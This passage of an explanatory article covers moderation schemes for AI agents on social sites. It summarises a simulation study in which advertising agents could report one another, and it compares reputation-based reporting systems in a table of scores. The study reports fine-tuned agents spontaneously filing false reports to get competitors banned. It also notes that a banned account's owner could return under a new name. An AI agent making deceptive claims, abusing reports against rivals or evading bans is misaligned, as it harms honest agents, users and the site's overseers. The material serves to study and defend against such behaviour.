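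None of these methods works on votes, because a vote contains no text. The site would have to record which model cast each vote, ideally with a signed statement from the company running the model. A developer could then exclude votes from its own models, or compare voters before and after a release. *Who Wrote This?* cautions that a valid signature does not prove the recorded history is true or complete.

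### Letting agents report one another

A site can also try to change what agents gain from bad posts. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated a social network where 16 to 64 agents advertised products for 15 rounds. In each round, 64 simulated users could vote for one post each, and every vote earned the post's author a point. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, banned deceptive claims. Agents could report one another, and banned agents earned no further points.

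Half the agents were meant to be bad. In one version, Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned the bad agents on harmful advice and insecure code, both unrelated to advertising. In the other versions, they prompted the bad agents to win at all costs, and in some of these they also encouraged them to misuse the reports.

When any report led to an immediate ban, the fine-tuned agents filed false reports against competitors. Good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones, although nobody had trained or told the bad agents to abuse the system. Ye and Steinhardt then compared four improvements:

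- **Checked:** a small language model examines each report before any ban.
- **Backfire:** the same check applies, but the site bans a reporter whose report fails it.
- **RepVote:** each agent has a reputation for accurate reporting, and the check takes place only when a target has attracted enough reports from agents with good reputations.
- **EscRepVote:** this is the same as RepVote, but each further false report costs more reputation than the last.

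For an agent with $v$ accurate and $f$ false reports, the last method sets the reputation at

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+k\,(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

where $k$ sets how harsh the penalty is. A new agent starts at about 0.67. With $k=3$, an agent with five accurate and five false reports falls to 0.13, while under RepVote it would still have 0.54. An agent can't keep its influence by mixing honest reports with false ones.

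The table gives the scores on the social network. A score of 1 means the method singled out rule-breakers no better than banning agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Fine-tuned | Told to win | Hinted to abuse reports | Told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on any report | 1.33 | 1.97 | 1.14 | 0.91 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 3.38 | 1.89 | 1.34 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 1.73 | 2.13 | 3.00 |
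| RepVote | 2.30 | 3.26 | 2.22 | 1.63 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 3.25 | 2.43 | 1.94 |

EscRepVote was the most dependable measure, coming first or second in 11 of 12 tests across this network and two other simulated settings. It also usually needed less checking than Checked. Backfire did very well against agents that filed many false reports, but it also banned good agents for honest mistakes.

These scores measure who gets banned, not whether the votes became a better guide to quality. Agents still earned points only from votes, so they had the same incentive to please voters, except where a lie might lead to a ban. In the internal check, a model read an agent's recent posts and the reporter's explanation. It could miss a plausible-sounding invented claim, and it would not correct for a taste that all the voters share.

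Bans were also permanent in the simulation, and no new agents joined. On Moltbook, where one person can register many accounts, a banned agent's owner could return under a new name. Under EscRepVote, the new account would start with a reputation of 0.67, which in Ye and Steinhardt's setup was just enough for a single report to trigger a check.
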